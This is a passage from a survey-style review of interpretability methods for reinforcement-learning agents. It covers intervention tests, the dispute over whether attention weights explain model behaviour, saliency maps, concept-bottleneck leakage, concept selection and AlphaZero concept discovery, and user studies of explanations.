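*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through a case of this kind. If we apply it to the corridor, each copy is 1 for red and 0 for green, and the agent turns left if either copy is 1. An explanation that mentions only the graph or only the LSTM predicts every normal turn. The two explanations are equally short, so preferring the shorter one doesn't help choose between them.

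Changing one copy at a time does help if it is done in both directions. Resetting one copy to 0 after a red signal has no effect, but setting one copy to 1 after a green signal makes the agent turn left. Adding a false memory therefore reveals a dependence that isn't visible when a true one is deleted. According to the paper, finding a set of interventions that distinguishes between the possible explanations is still an open problem in larger networks.

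Networks may also compensate for damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer's effect increased. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, studied agents that navigate mazes and play simple video games. Once an agent had settled into a task, its memory followed a regular loop. When the researchers disturbed the memory, it left the loop briefly and then returned. An edit made early in a corridor might likewise fade before the fork, so a researcher should check that the change is still there when the agent chooses.

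Researchers often test whether a network relies on a fact by removing the direction in its activity that a probe uses to read that fact, then seeing whether performance falls. Sometimes this doesn't remove all the information. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained a new probe after each such removal, and it recovered the original accuracy in every case tested because the information had survived elsewhere in the same layer. Jiang then repeatedly fitted a probe and removed what it found, and compared the damage with the effect of removing random directions. Most of the task performance turned out to depend on activity that had looked irrelevant.

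Because of these problems, a deletion that changes nothing is weak evidence that a memory doesn't matter. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that when changing a component does change the behaviour, that component is sufficient to influence it, but others may be too.

### The dispute over attention weights

HEX-RL ranks triples by attention, and Peng and colleagues describe the highest-ranked ones as the facts that "most influenced" its choice. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights can support such claims.

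Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention weights usually can't show what a model relies on. They studied networks that classify texts and answer questions about them. They reasoned that if the weights were faithful, removing the words with the highest weights would change the output most, and different weights would lead to different outputs.

Recurrent networks often failed both tests. The average rank correlation between a word's weight and the effect of removing it ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across datasets, where 1 is perfect agreement. For one negative film review, the network gave a high weight to "waste", but Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that emphasized "was" instead and produced the same prediction.

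Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation result but reject the argument from alternative weights. The parts of a network that compute its attention weights are trained together with the rest of it, so weights inserted by hand do not come from any working model. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can be one valid explanation among several.

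They showed that some of the original tests could not have settled the question. When sorting news stories, a network forced to weight every word equally scored 0.960, against 0.964 for one with learned weights, on an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect. That task doesn't need learned weights, so changing them has little effect. By contrast, equal weights lowered the score for detecting diabetes in hospital notes from 0.775 to 0.706.

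They then gave the learned weights to a simpler network that looked at each word separately. On the diabetes task, the simpler network scored 0.753 with those weights, 0.404 with equal weights, and 0.503 with weights from a network trained to make similar predictions with very different attention. The learned weights therefore contain information about which words are useful.

That is a good reply to the claim that attention weights are arbitrary. It is less helpful for finding out what a particular network relied on, because the most direct evidence of that is the effect of removing words, and the two sides agree on that effect.

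Part of the problem is that a recurrent network mixes each word with its neighbours before it computes the weights, so a weight on "waste" is also a weight on the words around it. Jain and Wallace found that the weights agreed much more closely with another measure of importance in networks that don't mix words this way. HEX-RL's graph encoder also combines each node with the nodes linked to it, so a high weight on the egg could partly reflect the nest.

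Later tests have had mixed results. In *CVTA* (2026), which predicts measurements taken at irregular times, hiding the three most attended variables clearly made predictions worse. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) tested a detector of fake speech in two settings. Attention matched the measured effect of removing inputs in one (a correlation of 0.62) but not in the other (−0.28), although attention patterns were equally stable in both. Whether attention is faithful therefore has to be tested separately for each model and task.

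In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested models that use attention over a knowledge graph, so their work is especially relevant to ranked triples. They trained question-answering models with a graph of everyday facts, then damaged the graph without retraining the models. The table gives one model's accuracy on two sets of questions.

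| Graph | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (a separate model) | 53.4% | 62.0% |
| Original | 57.2% | 68.0% |
| Every relation replaced with an unlikely one | 52.2% | 67.6% |
| All but ten links deleted | 51.0% | 67.6% |
| Relations replaced by a search for harmless damage | 55.5% | 67.7% |

On OpenBookQA, the model kept nearly all of its advantage with almost no graph left, so an explanation that cited particular triples would have been misleading. On CommonsenseQA, simple damage to the graph removed the whole advantage, so the model did depend on the links. But on the same dataset, a search algorithm found a graph of mostly implausible facts that preserved just over half of the advantage, so the model seems to have used the links partly as signals whose meaning differed from their labels.

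The same doubt applies to HEX-RL's explanations, although HEX-RL is a game-playing agent and these models are not. A researcher could use its attention ranking to choose which triples to test, delete the top triple and then a low-ranked one, and compare how much each deletion changes the probability of the agent's command. The researcher would also have to delete the same information from the full graph and the game's text, which reach the policy by a separate route.

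### Saliency maps of game-playing agents

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Researchers who study game-playing agents often make one by blurring or hiding small areas of the screen and measuring how the output changes. People usually draw conclusions from these maps about tunnels, enemies and plans, although the interventions did not change any of these.

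In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers had used these maps. They found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers. In 40 cases, researchers proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three claims came with further experimental evidence. Some claims could not be tested as stated, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

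The researchers then tested three explanations by changing the game. In Breakout, a player can bounce a ball through a gap in a wall of bricks to reach the top rows. One agent's map highlighted the area around the gap, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at it. When the researchers moved the gap sideways, the highlighting did not consistently follow it, even when they moved the ball and paddle too. The agent may have learned something about one part of the screen, or about gaps only in certain places.

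In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's own character. The researchers fixed the score, counted it down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. Resetting or randomizing it made the agent play worse, so the agent did depend on the display. But the map looked much the same whether the agent played well or badly, so it could not show how the agent depended on it. The tests also did not support a third explanation, that the agent watched enemies more closely as they approached, because moving an enemy nearer had almost no effect on its brightness.

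Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but can't confirm them. They studied agents without memory, and warn that their method would work poorly for repeated changes to an agent with a recurrent network, because the agent may remember earlier changes. A researcher could test such an agent by restarting it from the same saved memory before each change.

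### Overriding unnamed concepts in Go

Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, overrode an agent's concepts directly. Prism forms its concepts automatically, in three steps:

1. It trains an agent to play Go on a seven-by-seven board and freezes the part of the network that turns a board into a list of 128 numbers.
2. It collects these lists from many positions and sorts them into 64 clusters with K-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points around a centre. Each cluster is a concept, with a number instead of a name.
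3. It trains a new policy that receives only the number of the nearest cluster.

Pravetz took 500 positions and replaced the concept in each with five others in turn. The policy's move changed in 69.4% of these 2,500 overrides.

This result is less informative than it looks because the concept is the policy's only input and was bound to influence the move. The 69.4% mainly measures how often two concepts lead to different moves. The published p-value, about 10⁻⁸⁵, matches a test against a 50% rate, but a policy that didn't use its concepts would have changed its move 0% of the time.

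In a more useful test, Pravetz disabled one concept at a time by playing a random legal move whenever that concept came up. With no concept disabled, the policy won every game against GnuGo, a standard Go program.

| Concept | Share of positions | Win rate when disabled | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C47 | 33.0% | 90.6% | 9.4 points |
| C16 | 15.4% | 51.8% | 48.2 points |

The most common concept mattered much less than C16, which came up half as often. Ranking concepts by frequency, as a reader of a policy graph might, would have put these two in the wrong order. C16 may have mattered more only because good moves matter more in the positions it covers.

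C16 is hard to interpret because nobody has named it. Repeating the clustering with different random starting points produced substantially different groups, so another run might have no equivalent of C16. The win rates are also doubtful evidence of strategy, because another of the study's agents won 98% of its games while assigning every position to a single concept, which gave its policy the same preferences whatever was on the board.

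These tests also explain the new policy, not the agent that supplied the clusters. The two won about equally often, but as with the copies that act from a policy graph, this doesn't show that they acted for the same reasons. In Breakout, the score fell from about 15 points per life with the original agent to 0.3 with the new policy, no better than random play. The clusters came from still images, which don't show which way the ball is moving, so the new policy lacked that information about the immediate past.

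### Shuffling the facts in a graph

If an agent benefits from the facts in a knowledge graph, scrambling them should remove the benefit. Syed (2026), in *The Mechanism Matters*, ran this test on small grid worlds, including the key-and-door task DoorKey. The graph contained facts such as (key, opens, door), and Syed supplied it to learning agents in three ways. An action mask blocked picking up or toggling objects unless the graph listed the action as suitable. Reward shaping gave small extra rewards for progress, such as holding the key. The simplest method added a few features to the agent's input, such as whether a visible door was open.

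Syed then shuffled the links, so there were as many as before but they connected the wrong things. The score below is the area under the learning curve, which is high when an agent learns quickly and succeeds often. An agent without a graph scored 0.39.

| Use of the graph | Correct links | Shuffled links |
|---|---|---|
| Action mask | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Reward shaping | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Added features | 0.43 | no clear change |

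The mask and the extra rewards helped because of what the graph contained. The features made no real difference because they were calculated from what the agent could already see, so they carried 0 bits of information about the action beyond the current observation. A readable list of such features could describe the scene perfectly without contributing to the agent's choice.

In the mask, false facts did more damage than shuffled ones. When Syed gave false endings to the three facts that mattered most, the agent with the mask scored 0.00. With all three correct, the mask ruled out 26% of actions, none of them essential. With the false facts it ruled out only 13%, but it blocked 82% of the chances to pick up the key or open the door. Missing facts also lowered the score, to 0.34 with two of the three. With false facts, the agent that used reward shaping performed about as well as an agent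 without a graph.

In a further study, Syed used records of 16,912 intensive-care stays to train policies for treating sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. A medical knowledge graph made no detectable difference to the policies' estimated values, which were between 8.79 and 8.87 with margins of error of about 0.28. Only three of the five most relevant medical concepts had any links in the graph, and Syed did not test a mask, so this result doesn't show that such graphs are useless in medicine.

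The study tests graphs as learning aids, not as explanations. Syed trained a separate set of agents with each graph, so the shuffled links affected what the agents learned. With reward shaping, the finished policy doesn't receive the graph, so no triple can be the reason for a move. To test an explanation, a researcher would train one agent with the correct graph, then change a fact in the graph and see whether that agent acts differently. Raman, Chan and colleagues did this with their question-answering models.

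### How the four approaches compare

The four approaches have mostly faced different tests on different agents, so their results do not give a simple ranking.

| Approach | Best evidence of reliance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Acting from a readable graph | A mask blocks actions by design | Attention rankings of triples lack tests by deletion |
| Deciding through named concepts | Changing a concept value changes the action | The value may not mean what its name suggests |
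| Drawing a graph of behaviour | A copy acting from the graph scores about as well | The copy may succeed for different reasons |
| Reading a trained network | Editing the memory of a Sokoban agent changes its route | An edit may change more than the intended concept |

A strict concept bottleneck gives the strongest guarantee, because the policy receives only the values in the concept layer. It doesn't guarantee that the concept names describe those values accurately. For agents that weren't designed to be interpretable, editing the trained network gives the most direct evidence. A policy graph gives the least evidence of reliance, because recordings of an agent's behavior can't separate causes that always occur together. For a graph memory, the answer depends on whether the policy also receives input from text or a recurrent network.

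To decide between the approaches, researchers would need agents whose dependencies they already know. Studies of other systems show how this could be done. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) plants shortcuts in images, such as a patch that correlates with the right answer, and finds that a model can rely less on the shortcut without its explanations looking any more sensible. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants shortcuts in data that language-model agents analyse and removes them from a separate test set, so the drop in performance shows how much an agent depended on the shortcut.

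The corridor would suit a similar experiment. The signal would have both a colour and a texture, and the agent would store what it saw in a graph and an LSTM. Some agents would train where only the colour predicts the correct turn, and others where only the texture does. The experimenters would also connect the policy to the graph alone, the LSTM alone or both. If they connected only one, they would know that it must hold the relevant memory.

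Without knowing how the experimenters had built an agent, people using each of the four methods would then predict its turn after one of these changes: a false colour in the graph, a false colour in the LSTM, or an unfamiliar combination of colour and texture. The experimenters would score the predictions against what the agent did. They would also need control edits like those in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026), which compares each edit with no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target to check that the intended change caused the effect.

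A ranking of triples would be wrong if it attributed an agent's choices to the graph when the agent uses only its LSTM. Someone using a probe could make a similar mistake by assuming that the agent uses every copy of the colour the probe can read. The agents with both connections would be the hardest to explain, because training might have led them to use either copy or both. To find out, the experimenters would have to change the copies separately and together.

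## Are concepts chosen by people enough?

A policy that receives only a list of named concepts can't act on anything the list leaves out. Researchers disagree about how serious this limit is. Raman and colleagues argue that a short list of human concepts can support good decisions if an algorithm picks the right ones from a larger bank. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) argue that a superhuman agent may use concepts that people don't have, and that most research on explanation looks only for concepts that people and machines share.

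The two sides partly mean different things by "enough". A list of human concepts is enough for choosing actions if an agent trained on it performs well. It is enough to explain an existing agent only if that agent draws the same distinctions. Someone could build a good chess program on human concepts, but AlphaZero might still win by using other concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, uses a formal test of whether a list is complete:

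I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0,

where X is the input, C the true values of the concepts and Y the right answer. If the list is complete, someone who knows the concept values learns nothing more about the answer by looking at the input. For an agent, Y is the right action and X has to include the history. In the corridor, a list containing only "at the fork" leaves 1 bit missing at the fork. Adding "the signal was red" reduces that to 0.

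Espinosa Zarlenga argues that most real lists are incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need.

### A second fact hidden in a concept value

Suppose the corridor agent has an LSTM in front of a bottleneck whose only concept is "at the fork". If the policy received only whether the agent was at the fork, it would earn 0.5 on average. But the value in the bottleneck is a number between 0 and 1, and training can make it 0.71 at the fork after a red signal and 0.74 after a green one. A person correctly reads both as "probably at the fork". The policy turns left at 0.71 and right at 0.74, so it earns the full reward every time.

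This is leakage, and the concept loss does little to discourage it. The loss is −ln 0.71 ≈ 0.34 after red and −ln 0.74 ≈ 0.30 after green. A value of 0.74 in both cases would lower the average concept loss by only 0.02 but halve the agent's reward.

Leakage also makes corrections unsafe. If someone raises the value from 0.71 to 1, because the agent is certainly at the fork, the policy will probably treat the signal as green and turn the wrong way.

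In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of leakage. A concept's value may contain extra information about the answer, as in the corridor, or about another concept. They showed both in a task where the answer is yes if at least one of two concepts is true. If the concepts are independent and each is true half the time, the correct value of the first provides 0.31 bits about the answer, while a value that revealed the answer completely would provide 0.81 bits. When they gave the concept loss a weight of only 0.01, the learned value of the first concept very strongly predicted both the answer and the second concept.

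Their medical example shows why this could be dangerous. A network recommends cancer treatment from concepts that describe a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so the network may encode signs of spread in the value for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to grade.

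### Evidence and measurements

Leakage can occur even without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) had a network sort handwritten digits into odd and even using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the images, so both concepts were always false and accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. They had trained the concept predictor before introducing the odd-or-even task, but its confidence varied slightly with the shapes of the digits, and the network sorting them learned to use that variation.

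In another test, the answer was yes if at least two of three independent facts were true, but the list contained only two of them. When those two disagree, the third decides the answer. The researchers measured AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Using the true values of the two listed facts gave an AUC of 0.875, the most those values allow. A jointly trained network with two graded concept values scored 0.999, so those values must also have encoded the third fact.

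Adding an unlabelled slot for the missing fact did not fix this. The slot did not reliably encode the missing fact, and it sometimes contained information about the other two facts.

Several measures can detect leakage if the true concept values are known. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) subtracts the best accuracy possible with the true concepts from the network's actual accuracy, and counts any surplus as leakage. In the corridor, the surplus is 50 percentage points. This can miss a leak that merely makes up for badly predicted concepts. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage in bits:

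I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the answer, c the yes-or-no concept values and ĉ the graded ones. At the fork, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0, so the leak is 1 bit. With many graded values, researchers can only estimate this quantity.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares how well the learned and true values of concepts predict the answer, starting with the concepts least related to it. In one example, a network raises its score for the correct class, "male", by storing the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

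### Rounding the values or accepting the leak

Rounding every value to 0 or 1 before the policy receives it stops the leak. In the corridor, 0.71 and 0.74 both become 1, and the agent's average reward falls back to 0.5. The concept layer now accounts for everything the policy does, but to restore the reward, someone has to notice that "the signal was red" is missing and add it.

Rounding loses information even when the list is adequate, because it discards the degree to which each concept applies. *AnyBottle* (2026) compares graded and rounded values and finds that graded values need fewer concepts on every dataset, with equal or better accuracy on most. Rounding also removes a way to detect an inadequate list. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that if graded values predict the answer better than rounded ones, the list may need new or more precise concepts.

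Rounding the values doesn't guarantee that the names matter either. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts, meaningless to people, could capture a surprising amount about the digits. Each concept splits the images into two groups, and enough splits together nearly identify an image. Pravetz's Go agent also won its games using only the numbers of 64 unnamed clusters.

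Espinosa Zarlenga argues for keeping some leakage and controlling where it goes. Leakage is "benign" in this proposal if the leaked information covers what the concepts miss and if each concept's own information stays in the part of the network that a correction changes. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures the network's task error when all the named concepts are set to their true values.

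One test used photographs of birds and a deliberately short list of 22 concepts. A network with 500 extra unnamed values identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a network designed not to leak. The two predicted the concepts about equally well, and correcting concepts helped the leaky network more. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each network. The networks shared 4.3 of the five on average, about as many as two non-leaky networks trained from different random starts. Without the extra loss, they shared only 2.0.

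These results disprove the claim that leakage always ruins corrections. They are weaker evidence that the leaky network is equally interpretable. Its lead of 26 percentage points depends on unnamed information, and 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain any network's predictions, whether or not the network leaks. But if a network receives only the named values, they fully determine its answer, even when the answer is wrong. People who want to know why a network gave its answer therefore have a reason to prefer the one that doesn't leak, even though it is less accurate.

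### Leakage in agents

Nearly all of this evidence comes from classifiers. Grupen ran one of the few tests on agents. Reward fell slightly when true concept values replaced the predicted ones, and Grupen concludes that there was some leakage but not much. However, using true values removes prediction errors as well as leaks. If removing the errors raised the reward, it would have offset some of the loss from removing the leaks, so the leakage could be larger than the small drop suggests.

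Grupen also compared joint training with a version in which the task loss could not alter the concept predictor. The two earned similar rewards in a cooking game, which Grupen takes as a sign that leakage did not give joint training an unfair advantage. The digit experiment weakens this argument because leakage occurred there without joint training.

In the same game, agents coordinated mainly by the direction their partner was facing. When Grupen removed direction from the list and trained new agents, the new agents relied most on whether their partner had soup. They may have learned a different way to cooperate, or the value for "has soup" may have carried some information about direction. Rounding that value, or checking whether it predicted direction, would help decide between these explanations.

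### Choosing concepts that separate decisions

If a list has to be short, it should contain the concepts that matter for choosing actions. Raman and colleagues call a concept decision-relevant if removing it would make the agent confuse situations that call for different actions. They measure how different two states are by their *Q-distance*, the largest gap between their values for the same action:

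D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|.

At the fork in the corridor, turning left is worth 1 after red and 0 after green, so the Q-distance between these two states is 1. The *abstraction error*, ε, is the largest Q-distance between any two states that have the same concept values. If "the signal was red" is missing from the list of concepts, ε is at least 1.

Their algorithm, DRS (Decision-Relevant Selection), first needs action values from an agent trained without concepts. It then chooses at most k concepts from the bank to minimize the total Q-distance between states that the chosen concepts don't distinguish. The full version must also separate the pairs of states with the largest Q-distances first, and separate at least a set share of the pairs for which the original agent takes different actions.

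A result from earlier work on grouping states limits how much value the best policy using the chosen concepts can lose:

V\*(s) − V_c(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²,

where V\* is the value under the best possible policy, V_c is the value under the best policy that uses only the concepts, and γ is the discount. If ε is 0, nothing is lost.

### A loop of four states

Raman and colleagues illustrate this with four states in a loop. The agent can stay where it is or move one step left or right. Acting in state 1 or 3 earns a reward of 1, and acting in state 2 or 4 earns 0. With a discount of 0.9, the best policy is to stay in state 1 or 3 forever, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. From state 2 or 4, the agent first has to move, so those states are worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

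The agent may use one of two concepts. "The number is even" separates the states where the agent earns nothing from those where it earns a reward, so the agent can still follow the best policy. "The number is divisible by 3" separates state 3 from the rest, so the agent must take the same action in states 1, 2 and 4. Its best choice is to keep moving in one direction until it reaches state 3. The table shows the values if it moves right.

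| Starting state | Value with "even" | Value with "divisible by 3" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 8.19 |
| Average | 9.5 | about 9.1 |

With "even", states that share a concept value also share all their action values, so ε is 0 and the bound correctly guarantees no loss. With "divisible by 3", the agent cannot distinguish states 1 and 2. Staying in state 1 is worth 10, and staying in state 2 for one step and then acting well is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so ε is 1.9. The bound on the loss is then 2 × 1.9 / 0.1² = 380.

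No state is worth more than 10, so a guarantee of losing at most 380 is uninformative. The largest actual loss is 0.9, in state 1. At this discount, the bound falls below 10 only if ε is less than 0.05. At a discount of 0.99, the bound is 20,000 times ε. We can use the bound to confirm that a nearly perfect list is good, but not to measure how bad an imperfect one is.

The loop also illustrates the paper's lemma about adversarial errors, which assumes that an adversary can choose where the concept predictor goes wrong. If the predictor mislabels state 1 as even, it groups states 1, 2 and 4 together and separates state 3, just as "divisible by 3" does. Under the lemma, for any list whose predictors are imperfect, some pattern of errors raises ε to the largest Q-distance between any two states. An average accuracy of 99% therefore doesn't prevent this if the remaining errors fall in the worst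 place.

### How well the selected lists work

Raman and colleagues tested DRS in five environments, each time selecting a quarter of the available concepts. They compared it with random selection and two simpler rules. One chose the concepts that varied most, and the other chose those that best accounted for differences in action values. With perfect concept values, DRS earned more than the best of these in four environments:

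| Environment | Advantage of DRS over the best alternative |
|---|---|
| CartPole | 159% |
| Glucose control (insulin doses for a simulated patient) | 44% |
| MiniGrid | 28% |
| Boxing | 5% |
| Pong | none; DRS did poorly |

In MiniGrid, where the agent needs a key to open a door, DRS usually kept three of the four concepts for the direction the agent was facing. The two simpler rules left these out, although the agent can hardly navigate without knowing its direction.

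These percentages compare lists with other lists, so they don't show whether any list was enough. The absolute scores, which have a maximum of 100, are more useful for that. In CartPole, the score was at most 38 with two concepts, however accurate, and at most 43 with 85% accuracy, however many concepts were used. With three concepts at 95% accuracy, it reached 77. In MiniGrid, 95% accuracy was enough for a score of 93, but it was not enough for near-optimal results in Pong or glucose control.

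The proof that DRS finds the smallest possible ε does not cover the version tested in the experiments. The proof requires DRS to separate the worst pairs first, but Raman and colleagues dropped that rule in the experiments because it was too strict and lowered performance in CartPole.

Leakage may also have affected the tests with imperfect concept predictors, because the researchers gave the policy graded scores instead of rounded values. DRS did well in Pong with these scores, though it had done poorly with perfect yes-or-no values. Raman and colleagues suggest that its concepts made better use of uncertainty. A graded score for "the ball is above the middle" could also reveal roughly how far above it is, which the yes-or-no concept does not. Repeating the test with rounded scores would show how much this mattered.

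DRS also can't detect that its bank lacks a concept. To save time, it treats two states as identical if every concept in the bank has the same value in both. If the bank for the corridor described only the current view, DRS would merge the two forks before it began, so it would never report the Q-distance of 1 between them.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes can find many human chess concepts in AlphaZero, but McGrath and colleagues chose those concepts in advance, so their results don't show what else the network represents. Schut and colleagues searched for concepts without naming them first.

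They began with positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and several worse lines. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activity that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ is the activity along the preferred line and z⁻ the activity along a worse one. Among the directions that fit, they chose one with few large entries. The idea is that AlphaZero prefers the line because it increases whatever v represents. They reversed the inequality to find concepts that a good plan avoids.

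This produced many candidates, which they filtered in two ways. First, a concept had to be *teachable*. As the student, they chose an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. They kept the concept only if the student improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Choosing students that did not already know the concept removed 97.6% of the candidates. Second, a concept had to be *novel*, meaning that they could reconstruct v more accurately from network activity in AlphaZero's games than from activity in human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

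Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then studied three or four concepts each. They tried four puzzles per concept, saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
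| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for the changes they describe. With this larger error, the gain would still be hard to attribute to chance alone, but the evidence for it is weaker.

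It is harder to tell what caused the gain. The players may have learned the specific concepts, or they may have learned that the puzzles had surprising answers and started looking for unusual moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think experienced players are less susceptible to it. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero positions, although the researchers had used that comparison for their artificial students. They call the result a proof of concept.

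One puzzle shows what such a concept might involve. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black to push a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the protection of Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

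Provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess, and Schut and colleagues accept that the new part may be how AlphaZero combines it with other ideas. Their graph of how the concept relates to known ones shows strong links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. If the concept is only a new combination of familiar ones, a list of human concepts might still be enough, provided the policy could combine them in complicated ways. The novelty filter can't rule this out, because it compares patterns of network activity, not what chess players know.

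The study also doesn't establish that AlphaZero relies on the new concepts. In an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) strengthened concept directions inside the network and found that it solved more puzzles on the matching themes. But those were familiar strategic themes with human labels, and the researchers did not report the same test for the new concepts.

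### What would settle the dispute

A good test would start with a strong agent and train new policies on longer and longer lists of human concepts, including concepts about the past. Researchers would round all concept values so that small differences in them couldn't carry extra information, then measure how far each policy fell short of the original agent.

The researchers would then look for pairs of situations that had the same concept values but a large Q-distance according to the original agent. If the list contained only "at the fork", the first such pair in the corridor would be the two forks. People would see each pair with its full history and try to name the difference. If the concept they named also separated new pairs correctly, the researchers would add it to the list and repeat the process.

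If a short list closed the gap, human concepts would be enough to act on in that task. If the gap remained after many rounds, or the names people gave kept failing on new pairs, the agent would probably be using distinctions people had not managed to name. To test whether the list also explained the original agent, the researchers would have to change each concept inside that agent's network and check whether the agent's actions changed as the list predicted.

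For chess, the most useful addition would be a comparison group. In a larger group of strong players, half would study positions that illustrate one AlphaZero concept, and half would study equally surprising positions that don't. If only the first half improved on new puzzles about that concept, they would have learned something more specific than to expect strange moves.

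## Do the explanations help people?

Suppose someone watches the corridor agent turn left and reads "it turned left because the signal was red". The reader may prefer this explanation to another, or feel more confident about the agent. They may also correctly predict that the agent will turn right after a green signal, or do better at a task, such as noticing that the agent has stored the wrong colour and correcting it before the fork.

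An explanation can succeed on some of these four outcomes and fail on others. If the agent actually responds to the signal's stripes, people can like and believe the sentence about red just as easily, but it will lead them to a wrong prediction the first time a red signal has no stripes. Correct predictions about new situations are therefore better evidence of understanding than confidence, which is a person's opinion of how well they understand.

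There is little evidence on whether explanations of reinforcement-learning agents help people. Only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning included a study with users, according to a survey cited in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025).

### What people preferred in HEX-RL

Peng and colleagues tested HEX-RL, the text-adventure agent that turns highly weighted triples into sentences, with 40 people recruited online, most of them unfamiliar with the games. Each person read ten pairs of explanations from a pool of 60, drawn from *Zork*, *Library* and *Balances*. In each pair, one explanation came from the graph and the other was the piece of game text with the most attention. People chose which made them more confident that the agent was right, which seemed more human-like, and which helped them understand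 the agent's choice.

Most people preferred the graph explanations on all three questions, and the differences were statistically significant. Those who preferred the highlighted text found it intuitive but often incoherent, and found the graph sentences robotic.

The highlighted text was a weak baseline. When the agent used a key in *Library*, the text explanation was "The shelves are nearly bare". A reader can prefer the graph's sentences about the key without learning anything about the agent. A better baseline would be a sentence written by someone who saw only the scene and the command. That person could easily have guessed that the key mattered.

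Answers to the three questions were also closely related, with rank correlations between 0.67 and 0.89, so people may have been reporting the same general liking each time.

In another study, participants read a complete game and rated either the step-by-step explanations or a condensed explanation of the whole episode. The condensed version did significantly better on only one of five statements, the one about understanding the sequence of actions in light of the goal. The statement about confidence had also changed, and participants now rated how confident they were that they could match the agent's score by following the explanation. Peng and colleagues collected only ratings and did not let participants play to check whether they could. None of their studies measured whether people could predict what the agent would do.

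### Reading a policy graph

Liu and colleagues came closer to measuring prediction when they tested CAPS, which draws a policy graph with verbal labels. They showed 163 crowd workers a still image from Mountain Car, a game in which a weak car must roll back and forth to climb a hill. Some workers had a CAPS graph, some had a graph made by Topin and Veloso's method or by an earlier method from Zahavy and colleagues, which illustrates its nodes with pictures, and some had no graph. Workers with a graph first had to find the node that matched the image, and those who chose the wrong node were told the right one. The next question asked for the agent's likely next action.

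| Graph | Workers | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The paper's abstract reports that people interpreted the agent correctly 80% of the time with CAPS and 10% with the next best graph. The results table gives 70% and 16% instead, which is still a large advantage for CAPS.

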